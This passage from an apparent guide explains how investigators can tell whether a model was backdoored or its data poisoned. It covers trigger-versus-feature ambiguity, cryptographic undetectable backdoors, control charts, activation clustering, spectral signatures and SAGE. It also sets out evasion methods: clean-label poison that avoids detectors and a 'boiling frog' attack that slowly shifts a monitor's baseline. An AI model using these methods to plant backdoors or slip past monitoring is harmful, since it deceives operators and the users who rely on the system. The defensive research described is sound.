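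An investigator can test for this kind of resemblance. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Questions closer to that data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. A gradual rise in harm as questions get closer would suggest that the model had generalised from its data, whereas harm that appeared only with one exact phrase would look more like a planted trigger.

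Copies of the model saved during training may also help, though researchers disagree about when misalignment appears. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appears late in fine-tuning and that stopping early can avoid it. Betley and colleagues found that a model's skill at the coding task kept improving as misalignment grew, and they doubted that stopping early would solve the problem.

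None of these checks excludes an attacker who supplied the insecure code in the hope of causing emergent misalignment.

### Is a trigger different from any other feature?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data, a planted trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature. The paper defines a feature as any property that an input either has or lacks, such as cat ears in a photograph, so a trigger is also a feature.

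An attacker can also use a plausible feature as the trigger. The researchers pasted hats onto cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the altered pictures was then more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Some features work as triggers without tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the original ImageNet answer "tennis ball", and other researchers had found that antlers do the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

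Their last premise is that nobody has a mathematical description of natural image collections. If untampered measurements follow a known bell curve, a statistician can look for points that don't fit it. Photographs have no such standard, so there is no general reason to call a photo of a cat in a hat abnormal.

Suppose an honest photographer collects pictures of cats in hats, and an attacker produces an identical set of files. Any program that reads only the files must give the same result for both. Real cases are rarely this extreme, since pasting a hat into a picture may leave editing marks. Khaddaj and colleagues also support their claim with examples rather than a proof. But it follows that every detector relies on some assumption. Some assume that the trigger is small, but a hat can be large. Others assume that poisoned examples form a separate group inside the model, but attackers can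 design poison that avoids this.

The researchers instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be how strongly a model favours the given label on examples with a feature, after training on exactly k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k), the gain from one more example. If p training examples contain the trigger and each test model trains on a random fraction α of the dataset, about αp of its training examples will contain the trigger. More precisely, the researchers assume that at k = αp the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than any other feature that occurs in p examples.

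The reasoning is that a backdoor has little effect at k = 0 and a large one at k = p, so the gain must be large somewhere in between, but it may not be large at αp. The team tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models for each, usually on random halves of the data. In one attack, half the poison was enough for the full effect, so adding another poisoned example changed nothing. The strength score then ranked a poisoned image above a clean one only 60.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When each model was trained on 30% of the data, this rose to 99.34%. An investigator who doesn't know which images are poisoned could not easily tell that the first setting had failed.

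The detector built on this assumption worked well where the assumption held. In one experiment, the researchers removed the 10% of examples that looked most suspicious and retrained the model. Its accuracy on images containing the trigger rose from 19.90% to 85.06%.

Khaddaj and colleagues accept that a natural feature might be stronger than the planted one. They argue that the natural feature would then make a better backdoor, so a defender has no reason to prefer finding the planted one. That is reasonable for someone who wants a safer model, but an investigator wants to know whether there was an attack. The detector might flag the tennis balls, which nobody planted, and removing a fixed 10% of the examples would discard data even from a clean dataset.

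### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a dishonest trainer. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to build a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

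They prove two results, each limiting a different kind of observer. Both assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard and apply only to observers who lack the key and have realistic computing power (formally, their methods must run in polynomial time).

The first result applies to an observer who can query the model but can't inspect its weights. The trainer can modify any classifier to check its input for a digital signature that only the key holder can produce. The observer can't find even one input on which the modified model and the original differ.

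The second applies to an observer who has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on honest data but chooses random numbers with a hidden structure. The observer cannot tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. The researchers prove this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, but not for modern language models.

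Neither result protects a trainer from someone who has the key or controlled the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer used them correctly.

An attacker who only supplies data is in a weaker position, because they choose neither the random numbers nor the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably leave detectable statistical traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples produces a working backdoor, then training can learn the rule, and an investigator with the model's weights and equally many labelled examples can repeat the process to recover it. If the rule is too hard to learn, the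 attacker can't plant it this way either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a cryptographic combination of all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than guessing.

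In practice, the investigator may have one failure rather than thousands of examples. The proof also concerns recovering the rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor, and it excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has tuned to a secret key.

### Evidence from outside the model

An investigator therefore can't, in general, tell whether a model was poisoned from its behaviour or the statistics of its data alone. But a batch of training images with the same sticker and the same wrong label is hard to explain as an accident.

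The two identical sets of cats in hats may also have different histories. An upload log might show that one account added every picture in a single night, or the original files might show the same cats without hats. An employee might remember that a customer had asked for animals in costume. If the trainer was dishonest, useful evidence might be a record of who chose the random numbers, or a former colleague's testimony.

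The history of the data can also clear up a suspicion of poisoning. StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, has several very long undertrained tokens that could be mistaken for planted triggers. The project had published the data behind its tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could trace the tokens to a single document that showed how long a Java variable name can be.

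## What can a control chart reveal?

Knowing when a failure began can help link it to a change in the data. If an assistant started giving out a wrong phone number in the week that a contractor edited the help pages, the edit is worth checking. A control chart of the daily error rate can date the failure better than complaints can, because users may put up with a fault for months before anyone reports it.

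### Common and special causes

Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs developed control charts for factories in the 1920s. He distinguished two sources of variation. The first, common causes, are the many small influences that make even a stable process vary. A model with a constant 2% error rate may make 190 errors one day and 210 the next, depending on what people happen to ask. Nothing in particular went wrong on the second day, so an engineer who looks for a specific cause will waste time.

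A special cause is a change in the process itself, such as a worn tool in a factory or a faulty search index in an AI system. It can be accidental or malicious. A careless prompt edit that doubles the error rate is a special cause, and so is a newly planted document that does the same. Undertraining usually counts as a common cause. A model that has always failed on Polish questions adds a steady number of errors to each day's total, so the chart will not signal, however bad the answers are.

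### Where to draw the limits

The usual chart for an error rate is the p-chart. The operator calculates p̄, the share of wrong answers over a baseline period, and draws a centre line there. The control limits lie three standard errors on either side:

p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

Here n is the number of answers checked that day. ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), a guide from an NHS trust in East London, works through 20 days of data in which 1,268 of 1,893 cases were defective, which puts the centre line at 67%. With only about 95 cases a day, the limits are far apart, at roughly 52% and 82%, and they shift slightly as the daily number changes.

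The average run length is the average number of points a chart plots before it signals. If each point has a probability α of crossing a limit by chance, the average run length of a stable process is 1/α. For measurements that follow a bell curve, α is 0.0027, and the software company SigmaXL's guide *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives an average run length of about 370 points. At one point a day, that is about one false alarm a year. After a real change, the operator wants the shortest possible run length.

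A p-chart tests each day separately, so it is slow to detect a small but lasting change. Operators sometimes add a rule about runs of consecutive points. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of such rules in healthcare, gives an example of a moderate shift that appears as 13 points in a row below the centre line.

The CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up the daily deviations. Let zₜ be the deviation on day t from the baseline, in standard deviations. The running total is

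Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and the chart signals when S passes a limit h. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the operator wants to catch. While the process is stable, subtracting k keeps pulling the total back to zero. After a lasting rise larger than k, the total climbs. A second total, with the signs reversed, watches for decreases. In an example from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the plain sum of deviations stays near zero for seven samples and begins to climb at the eighth, when the process mean rises. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a software manual, recommends the method for small shifts, including gradual drift.

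### Five triggered queries a day

Suppose a system answers 10,000 queries a day and gets 2% of them wrong. It averages 200 failures a day, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so the limits are 158 and 242. An attacker has planted a backdoor, and five queries a day carry its trigger, which works 90% of the time.

With the backdoor, those five queries produce an average of 4.5 failures a day instead of 0.1. This raises the overall daily average from 200 failures to 204.4, a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. The p-chart then takes about 250 days on average to signal, compared with 370 days without an attack. An alarm is weak evidence of an attack, because the backdoor makes one only about 1.5 times as likely on any given day.

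A CUSUM chart does better. If the operator designs it for exactly this shift and accepts the same 370 days between false alarms, a standard approximation gives an average delay of about 55 days. By then the backdoor has worked some 250 times. The operator would also need a precise estimate of the baseline. Thirty days of data give the average number of daily failures with a standard error of 14/√30, or 2.6, which is more than half of what the attack adds. If the estimate is a little too low, the chart's running total will climb even without an attack.

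A narrower chart detects the attack much faster. Suppose all five triggered queries belong to a group of 50 daily queries that share some feature, such as a product name. The group normally averages one failure a day, with a standard deviation of 0.99, so its upper limit is just under 4 and the chart signals at four failures. With the attack, the group averages 5.4 failures, and the chart signals on about 96% of days. The attack adds the same number of failures as before, but the group has far fewer ordinary failures to obscure them.

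Nobody knows in advance which feature matters, so an operator might keep charts for 1,000 of them. A healthy group of 50 has four or more failures, enough to cross the upper limit, on about 1.8% of days. That is 13 times the rate a bell curve predicts, because counts this small don't follow one. With 1,000 charts, chance alone produces about 18 false alarms a day, and the operator would have to pick out the one real alarm from among them.

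The operator can raise the limit. *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, another software manual, describes setting limits by a chosen probability of false alarm instead of by three standard errors. For the groups of 50, the trade-off looks like this:

| Failures needed to signal | False alarms a day, 1,000 charts | Chance that the attacked group signals each day | Average days to signal |
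|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 96% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 43% | 2.3 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 16% | 6.4 |

With the limit at seven failures, the full set of charts produces a false alarm about every 17 days and catches the attack within a week on average. The operator can instead keep the limit at four and wait for a signal on a second consecutive day. Across the 1,000 charts, chance alone would make a healthy group signal two days in a row about once every three days, while the attacked group would do so 93% of the time.

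The example makes two assumptions that favor the operator. The first is that somebody checks every answer. If staff check only a random 500 of the 10,000, they will see a triggered query once every four days on average. The second is that one of the charts matches the trigger. Few operators would think to chart an invented string like the one in Souly and colleagues' experiment, although grouping failures by similarity might suggest it afterward. If no chart matches, the operator has to rely on the overall chart, which takes months to show the problem.

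### False alarms and delays in medicine

Much of the recent work on monitoring deployed models comes from medicine, where a slow alarm can harm patients, but monitoring is still rare there. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release.

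Control charts can quickly detect changes in a model's inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) simulated a hospital that sends 100 images a day to a model meant for chest x-rays. When the share of unsuitable images rose from 0–1% to 3–5%, their charts detected the change within two days, with few false alarms. Simple statistics, such as the mean and spread of an image's pixel values, could not separate chest x-rays from other images, so the team used features learned by a neural network. They found the three-standard-deviation limits best for spotting single odd images, and CUSUM better for slight, persistent drift.

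An input chart doesn't require anyone to check the model's answers. But the change in that simulation was at least 40 times as large as five queries in 10,000. Also, if poisoned training data has changed how a model answers ordinary questions, the inputs will look normal.

To chart errors, the operator has to know which answers were wrong, and using the model can make that hard to tell. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, consider a model that warns of a complication. If a doctor treats the patient and the complication never happens, a correct warning looks like a mistake. Counting only untreated patients can also mislead, because they tend to be at lower risk and doctors' trust in the model changes over time. These problems can cause extra false alarms. Feng and colleagues showed that a modified CUSUM can still control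 false alarms if, for example, the bias in who gets treated stays constant. They also used simulations to study how doctors who trust a model too much may take longer to discover that it has deteriorated.

The choice of measure also affects the delay. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that AUC, a common overall score for how well a model ranks patients by risk, is slow to reveal a decline. Separate checks on subgroups of patients are more sensitive, but as with the 1,000 charts, they need a correction for the number of tests, and it is unclear how much of the advantage remains after that correction. The strictest check in the paper looks for overconfident predictions in any subgroup. An alarm from this check may mean that the model has deteriorated or that it was never well calibrated.

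Large samples cause a different kind of unwanted alarm. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) points out that with enough data an operator can detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%, which hardly justifies retraining. It recommends an alarm only when the change exceeds a tolerance, such as one percentage point, and offers a method that also allows for errors on neighbouring days being related. A tolerance is sensible for deciding when to retrain, but it could be a mistake for catching a backdoor. The five triggered queries raise the overall error rate by only 0.044 percentage points, so they would never set off an alarm with a one-point tolerance. In the group of 50, however, they raise the rate from 2% to 10.8%, which is well above the tolerance. An operator who wants to catch attacks should therefore apply any tolerance to small groups as well as to the total.

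Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, across many monitors running at once. They leave out language models because they consider monitoring an unsolved problem even for simpler predictive models. Chatbots are also harder to monitor because two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a long answer is wrong.

### Alarms with innocent causes

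An alarm indicates that the error rate probably changed around a certain time, but not whether anyone intended the change. Feng and colleagues (2022) ran their CUSUM on historical data for a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. A version of the calculator that never changed set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals were treating different patients in different circumstances, which is enough to explain the alarm.

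*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews many other innocent causes. New clinical guidelines can make a previously correct answer wrong. A disease outbreak changes how many patients are ill. Retraining on new cases can make a model worse at old ones (catastrophic forgetting). The review also cites a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart and got a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that may be ordinary randomness in the chatbot's replies, but updates by the supplier could also contribute. A company that rents its model may therefore see its chart jump without having changed anything itself.

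### Poison in the baseline

A control chart compares the present with the past, so it can't detect a fault that was there all along. If the backdoor was already in use when the operator collected the baseline, the overall chart will have its centre line at 204.4 failures instead of 200. The chart for the group of 50 will have its centre line at 5.4 and its upper limit at about 12. As long as the attacker keeps sending five triggered queries a day, neither chart should signal.

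The group's error rate is still 10.8%, though, while comparable groups have 2%. The operator can find this difference by comparing groups on the same day. This comparison doesn't require an earlier period without poisoning, but the difference could again have an innocent cause, since some subjects are harder than others.

If the attacker starts using the trigger only after the baseline is complete, the chart can signal a change, but the alarm indicates when the trigger was first used, not when the data was poisoned.

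### The boiling-frog attack

An attacker can also move the baseline. Many monitors recalculate it regularly, because normal behaviour changes and an old baseline would produce constant alarms. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied this weakness in a monitor for Abilene, a US research network, in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). The monitor used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main ways a set of measurements vary together. It learned the patterns of normal traffic and raised an alarm when new traffic departed too far from them.

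The attacker in this study wants to carry out a denial-of-service attack by flooding one route through the network with traffic, without setting off the alarm. In the weeks before the attack, the attacker sends junk traffic along that route in irregular amounts, so that the monitor learns to classify large swings there as normal.

On clean data, the monitor missed 4% of floods. After an attacker's junk raised average traffic on the route's links by 10% for one week, it missed 24%. In the "boiling frog" version, the attacker raised traffic by only 5% a week, and after three weeks the monitor missed half of the floods. Before each weekly update, the monitor discarded any traffic it had flagged as abnormal, but each update on slightly poisoned data made it accept a little more the following week. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a 2009 paper by the same group, reports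 that the slow approach requires much less junk and only moderately more preparation time.

The multi-week tests used simulated traffic. Real Abilene traffic changed so much from week to week that the monitor often worked badly even without an attacker. The exact percentages are therefore less certain for real networks, though working badly without an attacker doesn't make a monitor safer.

A p-chart has the same weakness if the operator resets its baseline every month. In the system with 200 failures a day, an attacker could raise the daily count by five each month. Each month's average would then be only 0.36 standard deviations above the last, too small an increase for the chart to detect reliably. After a year, the system would have 260 failures a day, well above the original limit of 242.

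The simplest protection is to keep the first baseline and plot the current rate against it too. This causes some false alarms, because ordinary drift also accumulates over a year. Continual retraining involves a similar tradeoff. In Feng and colleagues' study of the nausea calculator, a version that kept learning from new patients stayed well calibrated through the pandemic, but a model that adapts to all incoming data will also adapt to poisoned data.

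Better statistics can make a monitor harder to poison. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) rebuilt the network monitor around measures of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. The new version missed roughly half as many floods as the original at any given level of one-week poisoning. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested poisoning on detectors that monitor industrial control systems for attacks and keep training on incoming data. The detectors were autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data and flag what they reproduce badly, and the poisoning worked for only a small set of attacks. Neither result would protect the monthly p-chart, because the attacker there shifts every day of the month by the same small amount, so even a baseline that ignores extreme days will move.

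### Matching an alarm to a change

An alarm comes after the change that caused it, sometimes long after, so the investigator should first estimate when the change began. On a CUSUM chart, the usual estimate is the day after the running total was last at zero. If the alarm came on 20 May and the total was last at zero on 28 April, the estimate is 29 April, and a search that starts with the changes made on 19 May will probably miss the cause.

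The investigator then lists everything that changed from a week or two before 28 April up to the alarm. The list should include:

- refreshes of the training data, and new or edited documents in the retrieval store
- model releases, including updates by an outside supplier
- edits to the system prompt and changes to the software
- changes in who uses the system and what they ask
- changes in how people or programs grade the answers.

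A change in how answers are reviewed is easy to forget. If a stricter reviewer took over on 29 April, the measured error rate would rise even if the model's answers were no worse.

Finding a change on the right date proves little in a company that makes changes often. If a team makes three changes a week at random times, there is about a 72% chance that at least one falls within the three days before any date the investigator picks. A data refresh on 27 April and a prompt edit from the same afternoon are therefore only candidate causes.

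The lab can separate the effects of the data refresh and the prompt change by running a fixed set of questions, including the recorded failures, on the system before and after each change, with everything else held constant. If the old data with the new prompt gives good answers and the new data with the old prompt gives bad ones, the refresh is the likely cause. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so each question needs several runs.

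If the replay shows no difference between versions even though the live error rate rose, the questions have probably changed. A new group of customers may be asking about something the model never learned, or somebody may have started using a trigger that had been in the model for months. The recorded failures help here because a fixed set of only ordinary questions would probably not contain the trigger.

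A company with many servers can get clearer evidence from a gradual rollout. If half the servers receive the data refresh a week before the rest, and errors in the affected group rise on those servers first, an outside event such as a pandemic is a poor explanation. The investigator can then concentrate on what the refresh added, perhaps 40,000 documents, which is far less to check than the whole training set. But the chart would look the same if an honest supplier had sent a bad batch.

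## What can clustering unusual data or failures reveal?

A control chart or a gradual rollout can narrow an investigation to one batch of data, but the batch may hold 40,000 documents. Clustering, which groups similar items, can help investigators search it. Clustering the training examples may reveal a planted group, and clustering users' failure reports may reveal something the failing questions share, such as a product name. Honest data and ordinary errors also form clusters, so investigators can use a cluster to decide where to look but not as proof of poisoning.

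### Activation clustering

Two methods from 2018 for finding planted training examples are still common points of comparison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, added a sticky note to pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. The trained model gave the same label to a stop sign with a note and to a real speed-limit sign, but it relied on different features for each. The researchers expected this difference to show in the activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce as it processes an input. Their method has five steps:

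1. Train a model on the whole untrusted dataset.
2. Run every training example through the model and record the activations in the last layer before the output.
3. Separate the examples by label, and compress each one's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split each label's examples into two groups with k-means, which assigns every example to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.
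5. Decide whether either group is poison.

The fifth step is the hard one, because k-means produces two groups even from clean data. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to tell whether the groups indicated poisoning, including comparing their sizes and calculating a silhouette score, which measures how well separated they are. When 15% of a label's examples were poisoned, the groups usually split 15 to 85, while clean labels split no more unevenly than 30 to 70. Clean labels had silhouette scores of 0.11 or less, but two of the ten poisoned labels scored only 0.09 and 0.10.

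The most reliable test was to retrain the model without the suspect group of examples, then have the new model classify them. If the new model mostly agrees with their existing labels, the group is probably legitimate. If it mostly assigns them a single different label, someone has probably mislabelled them.

On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when the researchers clustered the raw pixels. They also poisoned film reviews by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. Clustering then split the reviews labelled negative into a group of 4,798, with typical words such as "bad" and "dull", and a group of 479, with "good", "fun" and the signature. A reader could spot the problem from a few reviews in the smaller group.

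### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each training example an outlier score instead of sorting the examples into groups. Let R(xᵢ) be the list of numbers with which a late layer of the network represents example i, and R̄ the average of these lists for all examples with the same label. Let v be the direction, of length 1, in which the representations vary most. The score is

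τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The method removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model on the rest. The number removed is 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples the defender expects.

Suppose a network represents each picture labelled "bird" by two numbers. Four clean pictures are at (0, 1) and four at (0, −1), while two poisoned ones are at (5, 1) and (5, −1). The average is (1, 0). The squared deviations from it add up to 40 along the first axis and 10 along the second, so v, the direction of greatest variation, points along the first axis. A picture's score is its squared deviation along v, which is (0 − 1)² = 1 for each clean picture and (5 − 1)² = 16 for each poisoned one. Discarding the three highest-scoring pictures removes both poisoned ones and one clean one.

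Suppose the same two poisoned pictures are among 98 clean ones, with half the clean ones at (0, 1) and half at (0, −1). The squared deviations now add up to 49 along the first axis and 100 along the second, so the direction v switches to the second axis and every picture scores 1. The scores no longer distinguish the poisoned pictures from the clean ones, even though the two groups are as far apart as before.

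Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate poisoned from clean examples almost completely if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. ε is the poisoned share, and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. The required distance is 7.7σ with 10% poison, 24σ with 1% and 77σ with 0.1%. The method can work at shorter distances, but the trend suggests it would struggle to find 250 poisoned documents in a web-scale dataset.

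The researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with one label. The method usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images, and after retraining, the trigger worked about as rarely as it did on a model trained without poisoned images.

### Newer attacks

Attackers soon found ways to make poisoned data harder to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that a network represents much like genuine ones. When 100 of 800 images were poisoned, spectral signatures flagged 135, and in most tests none of them were poisoned. Picking 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisoned images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean examples can also be hard to separate when the trigger is a single pixel.

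Clean-label poison also evades the retraining test, because that test flags examples whose labels differ from a fresh model's predictions. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tried activation clustering against four clean-label backdoors. It cut the success rate of one from 91% to 4%, but the other three still worked 89% to 94% of the time.

Some of the poor results come from poor settings. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested spectral signatures on models that summarise computer code, using three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates. The usual settings were not the best in six of the nine cases. In one case, the backdoor worked every time after cleaning with the usual settings but only 4% of the time after cleaning with better ones. However, the best number of directions to examine depended on the share of training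 data that was poisoned, which an investigator doesn't know.

Le and colleagues also found that the share of poison removed poorly predicted whether the backdoor survived. In one test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model, more than 99.9% of the remaining examples were clean, yet the trigger still worked every time. An investigator who removes a suspicious cluster and still sees the failure may therefore have found the right group but missed a few of its members.

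Fine-tuning data for language models is harder still. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trained code-completion models on 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. In one set of tests, k-means clustering on the model's internal representations missed 67% to 91% of the poisoned files, and spectral clustering, a different technique from spectral signatures, missed 55% to 91%. Gao and colleagues explain that attackers design such code to look harmless, so it doesn't form a separate group. The low share of poisoned files, 0.025%, probably made the task harder too. The paper's own method, which starts from a reported bad completion, missed 3% or less.

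Screening the text directly may do no better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean finding all the poison with no false alarms.

*GradSentry* (2026) proposes a different signal, the gradient of each fine-tuning example, which describes how that example would change the model's output layer. A clean example should mostly reinforce what the model already knows, while a backdoor example pushes the layer's weights in several directions at once. But a clean example on an unfamiliar subject might do that too.

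### Honest groups that look planted

Suppose an annotator believes that wolves are dogs and labels 300 wolf photographs as dogs. These photographs will probably form a small, tight group among the images labelled as dogs. A model retrained without them, but with other wolves correctly labelled, will classify them as wolves. Chen and colleagues' most reliable test would then classify the group as poison, because the annotator's mistake produced the same kind of mislabelled data as a deliberate attack.

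Duplicates can form even tighter groups. If a web crawler saves the same page 500 times with slightly different headers, the model will represent the copies almost identically. A rare but legitimate subgroup can also form a separate group, such as x-rays from the only hospital that uses a certain machine.

Strongly marked poisoned examples can stand out even when the legitimate examples under the same label are varied. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and still sorted 99.9% of the examples correctly. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets" and removed every poisoned picture of a car from that class. Both classes contained poison, so these results don't show whether the methods would wrongly flag legitimate examples in a varied class that had none.

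Tao and colleagues ran activation clustering on normally trained image models. Many sets of only clean images had silhouette scores at least as high as those of sets with backdoor images. A high score is therefore weak evidence of poisoning unless the investigator knows what clean data of the same kind would score.

### What people can see

How much it helps to have someone inspect a suspicious group depends on what the attacker changed, as Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed in *META-SIFT*. They poisoned 100 images in each of 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a different attack on each set. Three inspectors examined each set, for a total of 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies.

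| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned images that inspectors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8% |
| Label and image | 10 | 11% |
| Image only | 5 | Over 86% |

These professionals were close to guessing when the labels were correct, since an inspector who flagged 10% of the images at random would miss about 90% of the poisoned ones. They also flagged 9% of the clean images. In a set of 1,000 images, they would flag about 82 clean ones by mistake. They would correctly flag 92 poisoned images if the attacker changed only labels, but at most 14 if the attacker changed only images. People might do better with images larger than CIFAR-10's.

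Zeng and colleagues also tested five automated methods on an easier task, picking 1,000 clean images out of a poisoned dataset. Several did worse than random choice. One method compared each image with a reconstruction of what the model treated as typical for its class. Against a clean-label backdoor, every image it picked from the targeted class was poisoned, although 90% of that class was clean. Spectral scores did better against that attack, with 94% clean picks, but did slightly worse than random choice against a label-flipping attack.

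Many detectors learn from a set of trusted examples, so a small mistake in choosing those examples can make a detector miss most poisoned data. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when its 100 trusted images were all clean, but only 3% when one of them was poisoned.

Meta-Sift splits a dataset so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. It picked entirely clean sets under a wide range of attacks, but finding all the poisoned data is harder. When Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift's ranking to discard the 1,000 most suspicious images, they caught at most 105 of 500 poisoned ones on average.

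### SAGE: starting from verified examples

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, starts from a few images that an expert has already verified. By default there are 22, all from the suspect dataset: two clean images from each of ten classes, and two poisoned ones. The researchers first trained a network on a separate collection of photographs to place similar images close together. SAGE then uses this network to compare every other image x with the verified ones:

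g(x) = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(τ · sim(x, xⱼ))

Here gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and sim measures similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. The constant τ, unrelated to the outlier score above, controls how strongly the weights favor the most similar images. If the weights of the two poisoned images add up to 30 and those of the 20 clean ones to 20, then g(x) is 30/50, or 0.6. SAGE removes any image that scores 0.5 or more.

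Han and colleagues tested SAGE against three clean-label attacks that use no trigger, each with 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000. For each attack, SAGE found at least 480 of the poisoned images on average and removed 769 to 995 images, of which 35% to 51% were clean. It reduced the attacks' success rates from between 15% and 100% of trials to at most 5%. EPIC, an older method that starts with no verified examples, removed over 19,000 images against one of these attacks but caught fewer than 100 of the poisoned ones.

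SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, which had worked about 90% of the time or more and still worked 13% to 46% of the time after it was applied. It also did worse on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where it found about half of the poison. When the researchers drew the clean examples at random instead of evenly from each class, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, several times as many.

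Han and colleagues didn't test what happens if the expert wrongly verifies a poisoned image as clean. They also point out that an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, though this would make the attack somewhat less effective. All the tests used photographs, so SAGE's value for documents is unknown.

SAGE could save an investigator a lot of work, but only after somebody has found the first few poisoned examples and shown that they are poison. If an investigator mistook two of the annotator's wolves for poison, SAGE might well flag the other wolves too.

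### Clustering failure reports

Users' reports are a much smaller collection than the training data, and every one describes something that went wrong. The film-review experiment suggests a way to use them, since listing the typical words of each group exposed the signature. A workable procedure is:

1. Collect the failure events, each with its full input, output, date, model version and any retrieved documents. Merge repeated reports from the same user, and add a random sample of successful answers for comparison.
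2. Convert each text to an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Embed inputs and outputs separately. A one-word trigger hardly changes the embedding of a long question, but a planted phone number may make the answers alike.
3. Cluster the reports with a method that can leave odd ones ungrouped. K-means would force every report into some group.
4. In each cluster, look for a word, topic or source that is much more common than in the successful sample.
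5. Write down the suspected feature, and test it on fresh inputs.

The fresh test is necessary because searching many features will turn up coincidences. If a cluster has 12 reports and the investigator checks 1,000 features that each appear in 2% of ordinary questions, one or two of them will appear in three or more of the reports by chance. The investigator picked the feature because it was common in those 12 reports, so counting them again can't show whether it matters.

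The investigator could write 40 new questions and ask each one with and without the suspected feature. If the system normally fails on 2% of questions, five or more failures among the 40 with the feature would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time. The versions without the feature show whether the new questions are simply harder than usual. Whoever grades the answers shouldn't know which version produced them. If the feature is a topic, it can't be removed from a question, so the investigator should compare new questions on that topic with questions on similar ones.

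A confirmed feature still has several possible explanations:

| What the failing cases share | Possible innocent cause | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| An odd word or string | Undertrained token | Backdoor trigger |
| A topic | Undertraining or a data void | Planted falsehood |
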